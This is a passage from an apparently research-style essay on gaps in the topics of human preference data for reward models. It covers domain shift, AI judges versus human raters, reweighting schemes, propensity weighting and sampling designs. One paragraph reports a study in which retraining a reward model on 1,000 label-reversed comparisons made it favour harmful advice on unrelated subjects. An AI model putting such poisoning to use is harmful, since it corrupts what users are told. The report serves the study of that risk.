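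Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested preference-trained language models, not reward models. In one test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarize news articles. An AI judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 90% of the time on Reddit but only 58% on news. Most of that gap existed before any of this training, when the model won 45% of the time on Reddit and 16% on news.

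Another test used training data from a Reddit forum where people ask engineers questions, then tried the model on cooking questions in the same format. The win rate fell only from 64% on engineering to 62% on cooking, but the model often answered cooks as if they were engineers. When a user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey flavour it, the model wrote at length about fat, smoke and oven fires. A second AI judge, told to penalize answers in the wrong style for a cooking forum, lowered the model's win rate by nearly 4 points.

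That loss is modest, and engineering and cooking questions are fairly similar. But the first judge, a general-purpose one, did not detect the loss at all, because it had no instructions about what cooks expect. It measured little besides general signs of quality, which had carried over from engineering to cooking.

### How much can a strong base model make up for?

Developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text about law, medicine and grief, including how people react to advice on these subjects. On an optimistic view, a few ratings per subject might therefore be enough, because they only have to show which qualities people want, among those the model can already detect.

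Le and colleagues' results offer some evidence that larger base models help reward models judge unfamiliar data. On the three helpfulness datasets, replacing a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the dataset used for training and by 6.1 points on the other two. With Qwen models, the gains were 1.4 and 2.9 points. In both families, the gain was about twice as large on unfamiliar data. Leading labs can afford much larger base models, so their reward models may lose less accuracy on such data than these did. Size isn't enough on its own, though. On RMGAP, a prompted 235-billion-parameter model did no better in pairwise comparisons than the best 8-billion-parameter reward model.

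Training on a small amount of preference data about one subject can also change how a reward model judges others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, retrained a leading reward model on 1,000 comparisons about medicine or finance, with the labels reversed to favor harmful advice. On seven other subjects, the model then scored harmful advice above sound advice about 86% of the time after the medical data and 97% after the financial data. Good preferences might spread as easily.

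Their control experiment is more worrying for topic gaps, because it taught a harmless preference. Both answers in each medical comparison were sound, and the more polite one was labeled as better. Before this training, the reward model never chose harmful advice in the test. Afterwards, it did so 9.5% of the time overall and 13% of the time on legal questions. Training it to prefer polite medical answers had made it less reliable at rejecting harmful advice on other subjects. The answers were synthetic and the training was unusually narrow, so a mixed dataset would probably do less damage.

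Attempts to build a more general reward model have had modest success. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained specialist models on three subjects and combined them into one model, which raised accuracy on general chat from 59.4% to 61.0%. Training a single model on all three subjects lowered accuracy to 58.1%.

Some subjects also require knowledge that the base model doesn't have. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on long encyclopedic, scientific and medical answers, where the better answer was the one written with access to a source document. Several scored between 49% and 54%, about the same as guessing. One rose from 54% to 68% after training on 27,000 synthetic comparisons of the same type. But a reward model that could look things up reached 91%, so the others mainly lacked facts rather than information about people's tastes, and more ratings from the public would do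 little to fix that.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. On a matter of taste with few ratings, a reward model's score may therefore reflect the leanings of whichever base model the developer chose.

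### Letting an AI supply the missing ratings

A developer short of ratings on tenancy law can ask a language model to compare the answers instead. This is cheap, and it can work better than relying on people's ratings of something else. Le and colleagues' table includes an example, UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. The reward model trained on those labels predicted the human choices in HelpSteer3 better than the one trained on Anthropic's human data (71% against 68%), and the choices in Anthropic Helpful better than the one trained on HelpSteer3 (65% against 61%). The Qwen models showed the same pattern. UltraFeedback may have had other advantages, such as responses of intermediate length. In both cases, a model trained on human ratings from the dataset being predicted still did about 8 points better.

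Karouzos and colleagues tried a cruder substitute. A larger model wrote new summaries of the news articles, and the team automatically labelled them as better than the human-written originals, without anyone comparing the two. Training on this data raised the win rate on news from 58% to 79%. Using the same method on Reddit posts raised the news win rate to only 63%, so most of the benefit came from having data on news articles. A tenth of the data worked almost as well as all of it.

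However, the summaries became much more alike. About 10% of them followed a stock pattern that opened with "The article discusses", compared with roughly 0.2% of the human summaries. The larger model used the pattern just as often. The AI judge didn't penalize this, since each summary was fine when read alone. If a developer filled every topic gap this way, the data on rare subjects would all reflect one model's habits.

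### Do AI judges want what people want?

*DSArena* (2026) compared three AI judges with human votes on 500 pairs of data analyses, and each judge agreed with the voters 66 to 67% of the time. The judges gave more weight to statistical justification, while the voters cared more about clear visuals and presentation. Replacing the voters with AI judges would have changed the ranking of the systems.

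How closely AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the task and the model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 matched the majority of three experts on 75% of items, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so on 50%. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked models to rate summaries of public opinion, and the correlation with people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. Newer models may do better.

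An AI judge should be measured against how often people agree with each other, rather than against 100%. When Karouzos and colleagues checked their AI judge on engineering and cooking answers, it agreed with people 62 to 80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69 to 77% of the time. On that evidence, the judge was about as good as another person. But the same judge had missed the engineering style of the cooking answers. Two people who disagree may also represent two groups of users, whereas thousands of labels from one AI judge all reflect the same leanings.

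The groups whose views AI judgments match best differ between studies. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups. The reward models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked language models what counts as reasonable in legal questions, and the models' answers were closer to those of older, white, male and more educated people. The two results are opposite on education, so a developer can't assume that a judge's leanings on one subject will hold on another.

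Elle's method turns a reward model's scores into a spread of opinion, so an indecisive model could appear to match a group only because that group's answers are also spread out. Still, Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the reward models away from their biases, so telling a reward model to take a neglected group's side may not be enough to correct them.

Written principles seem to offer more control, because a developer can state what a good answer about tenancy law should do and have a model apply the statement to each comparison. Le and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a large model writes reasons based on principles and a smaller model uses them to choose the better response. The method wasn't reliably better on unfamiliar data. Across all the datasets, its average loss there was 8 points, compared with 5 for the original labels. When they applied it to HelpSteer3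 with Qwen models, the resulting reward model matched HelpSteer3's raters 64% of the time, compared with 79% for one trained on the raters' own choices. But it did better on Anthropic Helpful, at 68% against 58%. The principles seem to have captured something general while losing what HelpSteer3's raters particularly wanted.

Principles also leave room for interpretation. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* applied the same written criteria as the experts but were consistently stricter. In a case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 language models read two responses, and both groups considered one warmer and the other more direct. The models favoured the warmer one by 15 to 6, while the people favoured the direct one by 4 to 3. Seven people are far too few to establish a real difference, and the warmer response was cut off partway. But a principle that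 asked for both warmth and directness wouldn't have determined which response was better, so the choice would have depended on the judge's own leanings.

A developer can test whether an AI judge suits a subject by comparing its choices with people's. On a subject with a topic gap, the developer lacks those human choices, and good agreement on programming is weak evidence of good agreement on tenancy law. However, the test needs far fewer ratings than training does. With 100 human comparisons on tenancy law, an agreement rate of 66% would have a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to rule out that the judge does no better than guessing. If all 100 comparisons came from landlords, though, the developer would learn only whether the judge agrees with landlords.

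## Can reweighting existing ratings correct the imbalance?

Reweighting means counting some ratings more than others so that the data matches a target distribution. It is far cheaper than collecting new ratings, and it can work well on topics that already have ratings from every kind of person. But a developer has to choose the target distribution before calculating the weights.

### Current use, the whole population or the stakes

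The simplest target is each topic's share of current use. If recipes make up a quarter of an assistant's conversations, they get a quarter of the weight, so training concentrates on the answers people ask for most. The shares come from usage logs, so nobody has to decide which subjects matter more. This target also suits anyone who thinks the people who ask about a subject should have the most say in how a chatbot discusses it. But it ignores people who tried the product, disliked it and left.

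A developer who wants to serve everyone could instead weight the ratings on every topic to match the whole population, using each group's share in the census. A public service might owe this to citizens who have never used a chatbot. However, the developer can use census data to decide how much the ratings of over-55s should count on pensions, but not how much pensions should count compared with recipes.

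The third option is to give more weight to subjects where bad answers do the most harm, such as evictions. This makes the most sense for rare subjects, which get little weight when ratings are weighted by current use. But rare subjects also have the fewest ratings to reweight.

A developer can combine these targets, because the decision has two parts:

$$q_{g,t} = q_t\,\pi_{g \mid t}$$

Here $q_t$ is topic $t$'s share of the total weight, and $\pi_{g \mid t}$ is group $g$'s share of the weight within that topic. $q_t$ could be based on how often people ask about the topic and how much is at stake, and $\pi_{g \mid t}$ on a census. These choices seem sensible for a general assistant, though a company selling to programmers would have good reasons to choose differently.

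Liu, Shi and Sun regard choosing what to estimate as the central statistical challenge when raters disagree. They list an average preference, the preferences of subgroups or of individuals, and a "robust" aggregate as possible targets. Reweighting mainly helps with estimating the average. In the end-of-life care example, new weights can change which answer ranks first, but if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, most of group A or most of group B will still dislike it.

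### What a weight does, and what it costs

For a comparison on topic $t$ by a rater in group $g$, the weight is the cell's target share divided by its actual share of the data, $\hat p_{g,t}$:

$$w_{g,t} = \frac{q_{g,t}}{\hat p_{g,t}}$$

The reward-model loss then becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_w(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_i w_{g_i,t_i}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)}{\sum_i w_{g_i,t_i}}$$

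where $g_i$ and $t_i$ are the group and topic of comparison $i$. Training multiplies each comparison's loss by its weight and otherwise works as before.

In the end-of-life example, group A supplied 900 of the 1,000 comparisons and group B supplied 100. To give the groups equal total weight, the developer weights each of A's comparisons by 0.56 and each of B's by 5. The blunt answer's share then falls from 73% to 45%, which is the correct figure for that population.

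The cost is a loss of precision. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted ratings that would give the same precision as the weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a dataset has 9,500 comparisons on programming and 500 on tenancy law, and the developer wants the topics to count equally. Each programming comparison gets a weight of about 0.53, and each tenancy comparison gets a weight of 10. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is $10{,}000^2 / 52{,}600$, or about 1,900. For an overall win rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from 1 point to 2.2. If the developer had collected 5,000 comparisons on each topic, there would have been no loss. (This assumes that single comparisons are about equally noisy on both topics.)

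The weights also don't make the result for tenancy law more precise, since it is still based on 500 comparisons. If all 500 came from landlords, each landlord's choice now counts ten times as much. Reweighting by topic alone can therefore balance the topics while giving an unusual group of people more influence over the reward model.

Reweighting would shrink the effective sample more for the invented site in the audit table, which had 10,000 comparisons on five topics. Matching only the topic targets would reduce its effective sample size to about 3,000. The site's owners also wanted each topic's ratings to come equally from three age groups. People over 55 gave only five ratings on tenancy law, so each would need a weight of 67. Under-35s gave none on pensions, so that cell has no ratings to weight. Leaving out pensions and matching every cell in the other four topics would reduce the remaining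 9,460 comparisons to an effective sample size of about 1,600.

Developers can use milder weights. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that several earlier studies found the square root of the usual weights to be robust. In the two-topic example, a tenancy comparison would then count 4.4 times as much as a programming one, rather than 19 times. Tenancy law would get 19% of the total weight, well short of half, but the effective sample size would be about 7,200.

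### HUMAINE's adjustment

When a cell has almost no ratings, a developer has to borrow information from other cells. Post-stratification can do this when combined with partial pooling. In post-stratification, the analyst estimates a result for each cell, then averages the estimates by each cell's known share of the population. If each estimate is just the cell's raw average, the answer is the same as reweighting the ratings. With partial pooling, a statistical model instead pulls each cell's estimate towards the overall one, most strongly where the cell has few ratings.

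Petrova and colleagues used both techniques for HUMAINE. Their model gives each chatbot $i$ a baseline skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u$ for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation. A positive adjustment means that the group likes the chatbot more than the average group does. The population score is

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_{a} \pi_a u_{i,a} + \sum_{e} \pi_e u_{i,e} + \sum_{p} \pi_p u_{i,p}\right)$$

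where $a$, $e$ and $p$ run over the age, ethnic and political groups, and each $\pi$ is a group's census share. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of the three traits on the same scale as the effect of one.

Suppose a chatbot's age adjustments are +0.3 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle group and −0.3 for the oldest, and that these groups make up 25%, 35% and 40% of adults. The weighted average is −0.045, which lowers the chatbot's score by about 0.03 after scaling. The census correction is small here because the groups are fairly similar in size, even though their tastes differ.

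The model uses partial pooling: it starts by assuming that differences between groups are small, and its adjustments grow only as far as the data supports. It adds the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics together, without a separate term for each combination. Its estimate for Black supporters of Reform UK, who account for 26 observations, therefore uses data from all the Black participants and all the Reform supporters. This is a reasonable way to make an estimate for a group with little data, but it would miss any preference specific to that combination.

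HUMAINE's finding that rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics comes from this model. In the UK, the Mistral model ranked second among 18-to-34-year-olds but tenth among over-55s. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries.

The formula adjusts for who rated the chatbots, but not for what they discussed. Weighting by census shares corrects how much influence each age group has but doesn't change the group's mix of topics, so differences in topic could still explain part of the age gap.

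The ties are consistent with this explanation, though they don't prove it. Participants aged 18 to 34 declared a tie on task performance 32% of the time, compared with 39% for the over-55s. On communication style, the tie rate was between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have a different idea of what AI should do. But simpler questions could produce the same pattern, because two chatbots that both get an easy question right are hard to tell apart on performance but may still differ in style.

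To check whether topics explain part of the age differences, an analyst could add an adjustment $v_{i,t}$ for each chatbot on each topic, average the adjustments using the target topic shares $q_t$ as weights, and see whether the age differences shrink. The researchers have already labelled the conversations by topic, so this wouldn't require new ratings. HUMAINE has about 24,000 comparisons, or roughly 1,700 per chatbot on average. Over 200 of those 1,700 would be about health, but an average topic would have only about 40. The check should therefore work fairly well for common topics. On rarer ones, partial pooling would pull the new adjustments towards zero, so the analyst might miss a moderate effect.

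### Lessons from film and song ratings

Recommender systems researchers have studied a similar problem for longer, because people also choose which films to watch and which songs to rate. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, imagine horror fans who would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and romance fans who would do the reverse. Since people mostly rate films they like, the data contains few one-star ratings, so a system could predict the missing ratings badly and still look accurate.

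Their remedy is inverse-propensity weighting. A propensity is the chance that a particular rating appears in the data, and each rating gets a weight of one divided by its propensity. If a horror fan has a 1-in-50 chance of rating a given romance, that rating counts 50 times, to stand in for the 49 that are missing. With $U$ users and $I$ items, the estimated average error of a set of predictions is

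$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U \cdot I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

where $\delta_{u,i}$ is the error for user $u$ on item $i$, and $P_{u,i}$ is the propensity. The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct and none of them is zero. This is the overlap condition again. Very small propensities produce huge weights, so Schnabel and colleagues note that it may pay to overestimate them, accepting some bias in return for less noise.

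In a simulation where only 5% of ratings were visible, two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026. The unweighted estimates of these errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. The weighted estimates matched the true values.

They also tested the method on real ratings. Yahoo's music service had over 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves, plus a test set in which 5,400 users each rated ten random songs. Weighting cut the mean squared error on the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller test, in which 290 online workers rated coats, the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two tests differed in many ways, including how the researchers estimated the propensities. For the coats, they relied on recorded traits such as age, gender and interest in fashion. For Yahoo, they used about 2,700 of the random ratings, so the larger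 improvement depended partly on ratings that people hadn't chosen to give.

For chatbots, the propensity would be the chance that a given kind of rater raises a given topic. Thousands of people can rate the same song, but most prompts are unique, so a developer can estimate propensities only for broad topics. The recommender formula also gives every pair of user and item equal importance, so a chatbot developer would have to multiply each weight by the target share chosen earlier.

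### Motives that nobody recorded

More seriously, people may raise a topic for reasons the site doesn't know. Suppose 1,000 people look identical in its records, but 100 of them are caring for a dying relative. Half of the carers ask about end-of-life care, compared with 5% of the others. 90% of the carers prefer gentle answers, compared with 40% of the others.

The site receives 50 ratings from carers and 45 from other people. Of these 95 ratings, 63 (66%) favour the gentle answer, compared with 45% among all 1,000 people. Because the site can't tell the groups apart, it estimates the same 9.5% propensity to rate for everyone, so every rating gets the same weight and the result stays at 66%. If the site knew who the carers were, it could use the true propensities, 50% for carers and 5% for others, and the weighted result would be exactly 45%.

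Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations*, proved the general result. Even if the propensities are accurate given everything on record, the error that remains is

$$\text{bias} = \operatorname{Cov}\left(\frac{o - p}{p},\ e\right)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the rating appears in the data and 0 if it doesn't, $p$ is the estimated propensity, and $e$ is the quantity being averaged, such as whether the person prefers the gentle answer. The bias, which is 21 points in the example, disappears only if the unrecorded reasons for giving a rating are unrelated to taste. Li and colleagues proved the same for "doubly robust" methods, which also predict the missing ratings.

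A site can't test for this using its own data. *Reconsidering Learning Objectives in Unbiased Recommendation with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) notes that the assumption would be safe only if the records included every factor that affects people's decisions, and that privacy rules make such complete records even harder to get. Public comparison sites have less information about their users than most recommender systems do. LMArena and compar:IA don't even know their voters' ages, so they could reweight by topic but not by voter group.

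One response is sensitivity analysis, which estimates how wrong the result could be if the effect of hidden motives stayed within a set limit. If the site assumes that each person's true propensity lies between half and double its estimate, the share who prefer gentle answers could be anywhere from 33% to 89%, a range too wide to show which answer most people want. The limit is also a guess, and in this example it is wrong, because the carers' true propensity is over five times the estimate. *PUID* (2026) adds that a single limit for everyone fits poorly, since hidden motives probably matter more for people about whom the system has little information.

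Li and colleagues instead use a small set of ratings on randomly assigned items. They adjust the weights on the self-chosen ratings until the average prediction error matches the error on the random ones, while keeping the weights as even as possible. Using the random ratings only to tune the propensities still leaves bias from the hidden motives. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be asking randomly chosen people to judge end-of-life answers, including people who would never have raised the subject.

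### Do the weights survive training?

Even correct weights help only if they change the trained model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that in large neural networks they may not. A small model can't fit every training example, so the weights affect which ones it gets wrong, but a network large enough to fit them all has no training errors for the weights to shift.

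Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting images of one animal up to 256 times as heavily as images of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but the effect usually disappeared after enough passes through the data. The differently weighted networks then agreed with one another about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting points. Removing some of the cat or dog images from the training data did change the predictions, and weighting the remaining images of that animal more heavily didn't undo the change.

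BERT, a language model, showed the same pattern when trained to recognize paraphrases. But the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize, while developers normally train BERT on such a task for three or four. A reward model trained for one or two passes might therefore keep much of the effect.

Later work mostly supports this reading. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of two others. Without weights, it learned to separate the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all four at a similar pace, by about step 70. The weights speed up learning about rare classes, but the paper's theoretical analysis of a simplified network implies that, with long enough training, the network learns the same thing without them.

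Developers can also preserve the weights' effect with L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameter values, but this is less reliable. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) warns that weights can still influence a network without necessarily improving its performance on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), which repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiments, found that the penalty restored some of the effect only when the training data was balanced. Data with a topic gap is unbalanced by definition. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, a concern because developers build reward models on ever larger language models.

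These experiments mostly weighted the possible answers, such as "cat" and "dog", whereas a topic weight applies to a kind of question whose right answer varies from one comparison to the next. The studies are a reason to check whether topic weights have worked by measuring accuracy on each topic before and after weighting. They don't show how quickly the effect of the weights would fade in a reward model.

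### Making the reward model treat groups equally

Instead of setting weights in advance, a developer can change what training tries to achieve. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, add a penalty to the usual loss when a reward model treats groups of people differently:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

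Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $C$ measures the gap between the groups, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, which grows during training while the gap is too large. In the simplest of the three versions, the gap is the difference between the average probabilities the model gives to each group's preferred answers.

This leads to a different target from a population average. In the end-of-life example, 80% of group A and 10% of group B prefer the blunt answer. A reward model that has no information about who is asking can fit both groups equally well only by giving each answer a 50% chance. That result doesn't depend on how many ratings each group supplied, but the model then scores the two answers equally, although 55% of the population wants the gentle one.

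Choi and colleagues trained three small language models on PRISM. They tested the models for stereotypes with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, and for toxic text with HolisticBias. The simplest version of their method cut Gemma 2 2B's bias score on ambiguous BBQ questions from 14.7 to 6.8, and accuracy barely changed. The other two models improved by less. Because the comparison was with the original models, some of the improvement may come from training on PRISM rather than from the penalty.

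Neither benchmark tests topic imbalance. A developer could treat topics as the groups, because the method also accepts attributes of the prompt. The reward model would then have to predict choices about tenancy law as well as it predicts choices about programming, but it could do so partly by getting worse at programming. Choi and colleagues' fairness guarantee also weakens as the smallest group shrinks. The error from limited data is ten times larger when that group has 100 comparisons than when it has 10,000, and they acknowledge that reducing it requires balanced data collection.

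### Choosing weights by their measured effect

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculate a separate weight for every comparison. They first train a reward model normally, then generate many slightly altered copies that still fit the data well. If the copies that do better on a certain training comparison also tend to do better on a benchmark, giving that comparison more weight should improve the benchmark result. The strength of this link is the comparison's susceptibility. The researchers then state which benchmark results they want to change, and solve for the weights:

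$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\hat\chi^{+} d\mu)_j$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the weight of comparison $j$, $\hat\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities, $d\mu$ is the desired change, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The superscript $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest adjustment to the weights that should produce the change.

In one experiment, reweighting the ratings made a 9-billion-parameter reward model rely less on length and formatting. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 57% on the hard cases in the RM-Bench benchmark, which pair a correct answer with a wrong one that is longer or more elaborately formatted. On easy cases, where the better-looking answer is also the correct one, accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. The model made only one pass through the training data, so weighting the ratings can clearly affect a fairly large reward model trained that way.

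The weights also lowered accuracy on some harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the easy cases of this type, accuracy fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced most of the loss to 2,112 comparisons in which people had preferred a much longer answer to a short refusal. The method had sharply reduced the weight of these comparisons, apparently in part because people had chosen the longer answer. Resetting those weights to 1 cut the loss from 44 percentage points to 13. A developer who reweights ratings to improve accuracy on one subject should therefore check accuracy on the others.

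About 5% of the comparisons received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in these. That may be acceptable on RM-Bench, where one answer is objectively better, but swapping answers about end-of-life care would mean training on the opposite of what some people said they wanted. The calculation also took a lot of computing, about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, although the same weights worked almost as well or better on a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

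Wang, Donoway and Murfet didn't test topic imbalance either, but their results show that the same weights can help one subject much more than another. Accuracy on hard cases rose by 36 points for general chat and by 0.3 points for code.

To use the method on tenancy law, a developer would need a benchmark of tenancy comparisons judged by a suitable mix of people. The benchmark might not have to be large, since RM-Bench covers general chat with only 129 prompts. But if the only existing ratings come from landlords, the developer would first have to collect some from tenants.

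## Does assigning or stratifying topics close the gaps?

If no tenant has rated an answer about tenancy law, reweighting can't help, and a site has to collect new ratings. It can decide in advance what they will be about. Random assignment means picking each rater's prompt by chance. Stratified sampling means setting how many ratings to collect on each topic, from each group, or from each combination of the two.

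### Why random assignment works and quotas may not

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 people are caring for a dying relative, and 45% of the 1,000 prefer gentle answers about end-of-life care. When people choose their own topics, 66% of ratings favor the gentle answer, because carers supply over half of the ratings and most of them prefer it.

Suppose the site instead picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and shows them all the same question about end-of-life care. About 20 of them will be carers, and the gentle answer will win about 90 of the 200 ratings, or 45%. The site gets the right figure without knowing who the carers are or that caring for someone affects people's preferences. Reweighting can't do this, because it needs a record of whatever drives people's choices.

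A quota doesn't have the same effect if people still choose their topics. If the site stays open until visitors have asked 200 questions about end-of-life care, carers will still ask just over half of them, and the gentle answer will still win 66%. The topic will have plenty of ratings, but from the same unusual mix of people. Separate quotas for each age group wouldn't help if carers of every age raise the subject more often than other people.

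Telling everyone to ask about end-of-life care works better, because people who would never have raised the topic now take part. But participants still choose their own questions. Carers might ask about pain relief and everyone else about living wills, and then the ratings on pain relief would again come mostly from carers. To completely remove the link between who people are and which questions they rate, the site has to assign the exact prompt.

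Random assignment can still give a skewed result if people skip the prompts they are assigned. If half of the carers skipped the subject because it was too painful, the gentle answer would win 43% instead of 45%. That error is much smaller than the original 21 points, but a site should still record which prompts people skip. Random assignment also can't make a site's raters representative of a wider population. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want it combined with a representative population, which a comparison site's volunteers are not.

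Assigning or stratifying topics also doesn't settle disagreements between raters. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers gentle, neutral, blunt, and the other 40% rank them neutral, blunt, gentle. The gentle answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The neutral answer wins 40% against the gentle one and 100% against the blunt one, an average of 70%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would score the neutral answer highest, although most people like the gentle one best. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over raters in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how well they do on average against the rest. The neutral answer might be a fair compromise, but someone has to decide whether it is.

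### Dividing 1,000 comparisons

A site that assigns prompts also has to decide how many ratings each topic gets. Suppose it can collect 1,000 comparisons between two models, and its target mix of topics is 70% programming, 20% recipes and 10% tenancy law. Proportional allocation follows those shares, while equal allocation gives every topic the same number of comparisons.

For two evenly matched models, the standard errors of the win rate (each about half the margin of error) are:

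| Topic | Proportional: ratings | Proportional: standard error | Equal: ratings | Equal: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (70%) | 700 | 1.9 points | 333 | 2.7 points |
| Recipes (20%) | 200 | 3.5 points | 333 | 2.7 points |
| Tenancy law (10%) | 100 | 5.0 points | 333 | 2.7 points |
| Overall, weighted by target share | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1,000 | 2.0 points |

Proportional allocation gives a more precise overall estimate, but it leaves the tenancy law estimate so imprecise that a model winning 58% of its comparisons there might be no better than its rival. Equal allocation is a good choice when topic gaps are a concern, because it nearly halves the standard error on tenancy law and adds only 0.4 points to the overall one.

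Both methods ignore the fact that some topics need fewer ratings than others. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer, a small sample will show it. The rule that makes the overall standard error as small as possible, known as Neyman allocation, gives more ratings to topics where people disagree:

$$n_t = n\,\frac{q_t\,\sigma_t}{\sum_s q_s\,\sigma_s}, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of ratings on topic $t$, $n$ is the total, $q_t$ is the topic's target share, and $s$ runs over all topics. One model wins a share $p_t$ of the comparisons on the topic, and $\sigma_t$ measures disagreement, which is largest when people split evenly and zero when they all agree. Suppose that model wins 95% of comparisons on programming, 80% on recipes and 50% on tenancy law. The last column of the next table shows a different rule, which makes $n_t$ proportional to $\sigma_t^2$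 so that every topic has the same standard error.

| | Proportional | Neyman | Same precision on every topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings on programming | 700 | 540 | 104 |
| Ratings on recipes | 200 | 283 | 350 |
| Ratings on tenancy law | 100 | 177 | 546 |
| Standard error on tenancy law | 5.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Standard error overall | 0.95 points | 0.89 points | 1.6 points |

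Neyman allocation moves many ratings between topics but barely improves the overall figure. Its main benefit is extra precision on tenancy law. A site that wants a usable answer on every subject should shift ratings further and accept a less precise overall figure, even though a topic with a target share of one tenth then takes over half of the budget. Neyman's rule also adjusts for cost. If a rating on tenancy law costs four times as much because a lawyer has to give it, the rule halves that topic's ratings relative to the others.

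The site won't know $\sigma_t$ in advance, so it needs a small pilot to estimate it. It should also check why votes split, because they divide evenly both when people have different tastes and when two answers are practically the same, as with the replies to greetings on LMArena. Without that check, a site following the rule could spend much of its budget on greetings.

### PRISM's three instructions

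In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues used the mildest form of control. Each participant held two open, two values and two controversy conversations, and chose the type of each before typing anything. Participants were asked to raise something important to them or that represented their values in a values conversation, and something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about in a controversy conversation.

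These short instructions changed the topics a great deal. Open conversations more often covered popular culture, recipes and travel. The values instruction led to more conversations about relationships, finding work, and religion. The controversy instruction led to more about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Of the 22 topics, only climate change had no significant link to the type of conversation.

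The examples in an instruction may affect what people talk about as much as its aim does. The values instruction gave work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture as examples, and the topics it encouraged closely match the first few. Someone whose values centre on animals or the sea might have talked about those if the instruction had given no examples.

PRISM's instructions filled some gaps but opened others. None of its 22 topics is programming, although 27% of the participants who had used language models before had used them for programming help. Only 111 opening prompts, or 1.4%, fell under health and wellness, compared with 12.9% of conversations in HUMAINE, which gave people no such instructions. The two projects sorted topics differently, and nearly a third of PRISM's prompts fitted no topic, but these facts probably don't explain a ninefold difference. A developer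 who trained only on PRISM would have far more preference data on contested issues such as abortion than on everyday health problems such as back pain.

Even with the instructions, topics also still varied with raters' demographics, since the demographic differences in PRISM's regressions remain after accounting for conversation type.

### Community Alignment's shared prompts

Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, people chose the best of four responses, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median person held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

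People first judged responses to preset prompts and then wrote their own prompts, following almost the same values instruction as in PRISM. When a conversation opened with a preset prompt, they still wrote all the later messages themselves. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The English set had only 1,146 preset prompts, so the larger number presumably counts translations separately.

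Shared prompts separate taste from topic because everyone chooses between responses to the same request. If Italians and Brazilians prefer different responses to an identical request for a wedding toast, the difference can't be due to Italians preferring to talk about weddings. PRISM's few shared prompts came from people who had all chosen to ask the same question, whereas Community Alignment also gave its prompts to people who would never have typed them.

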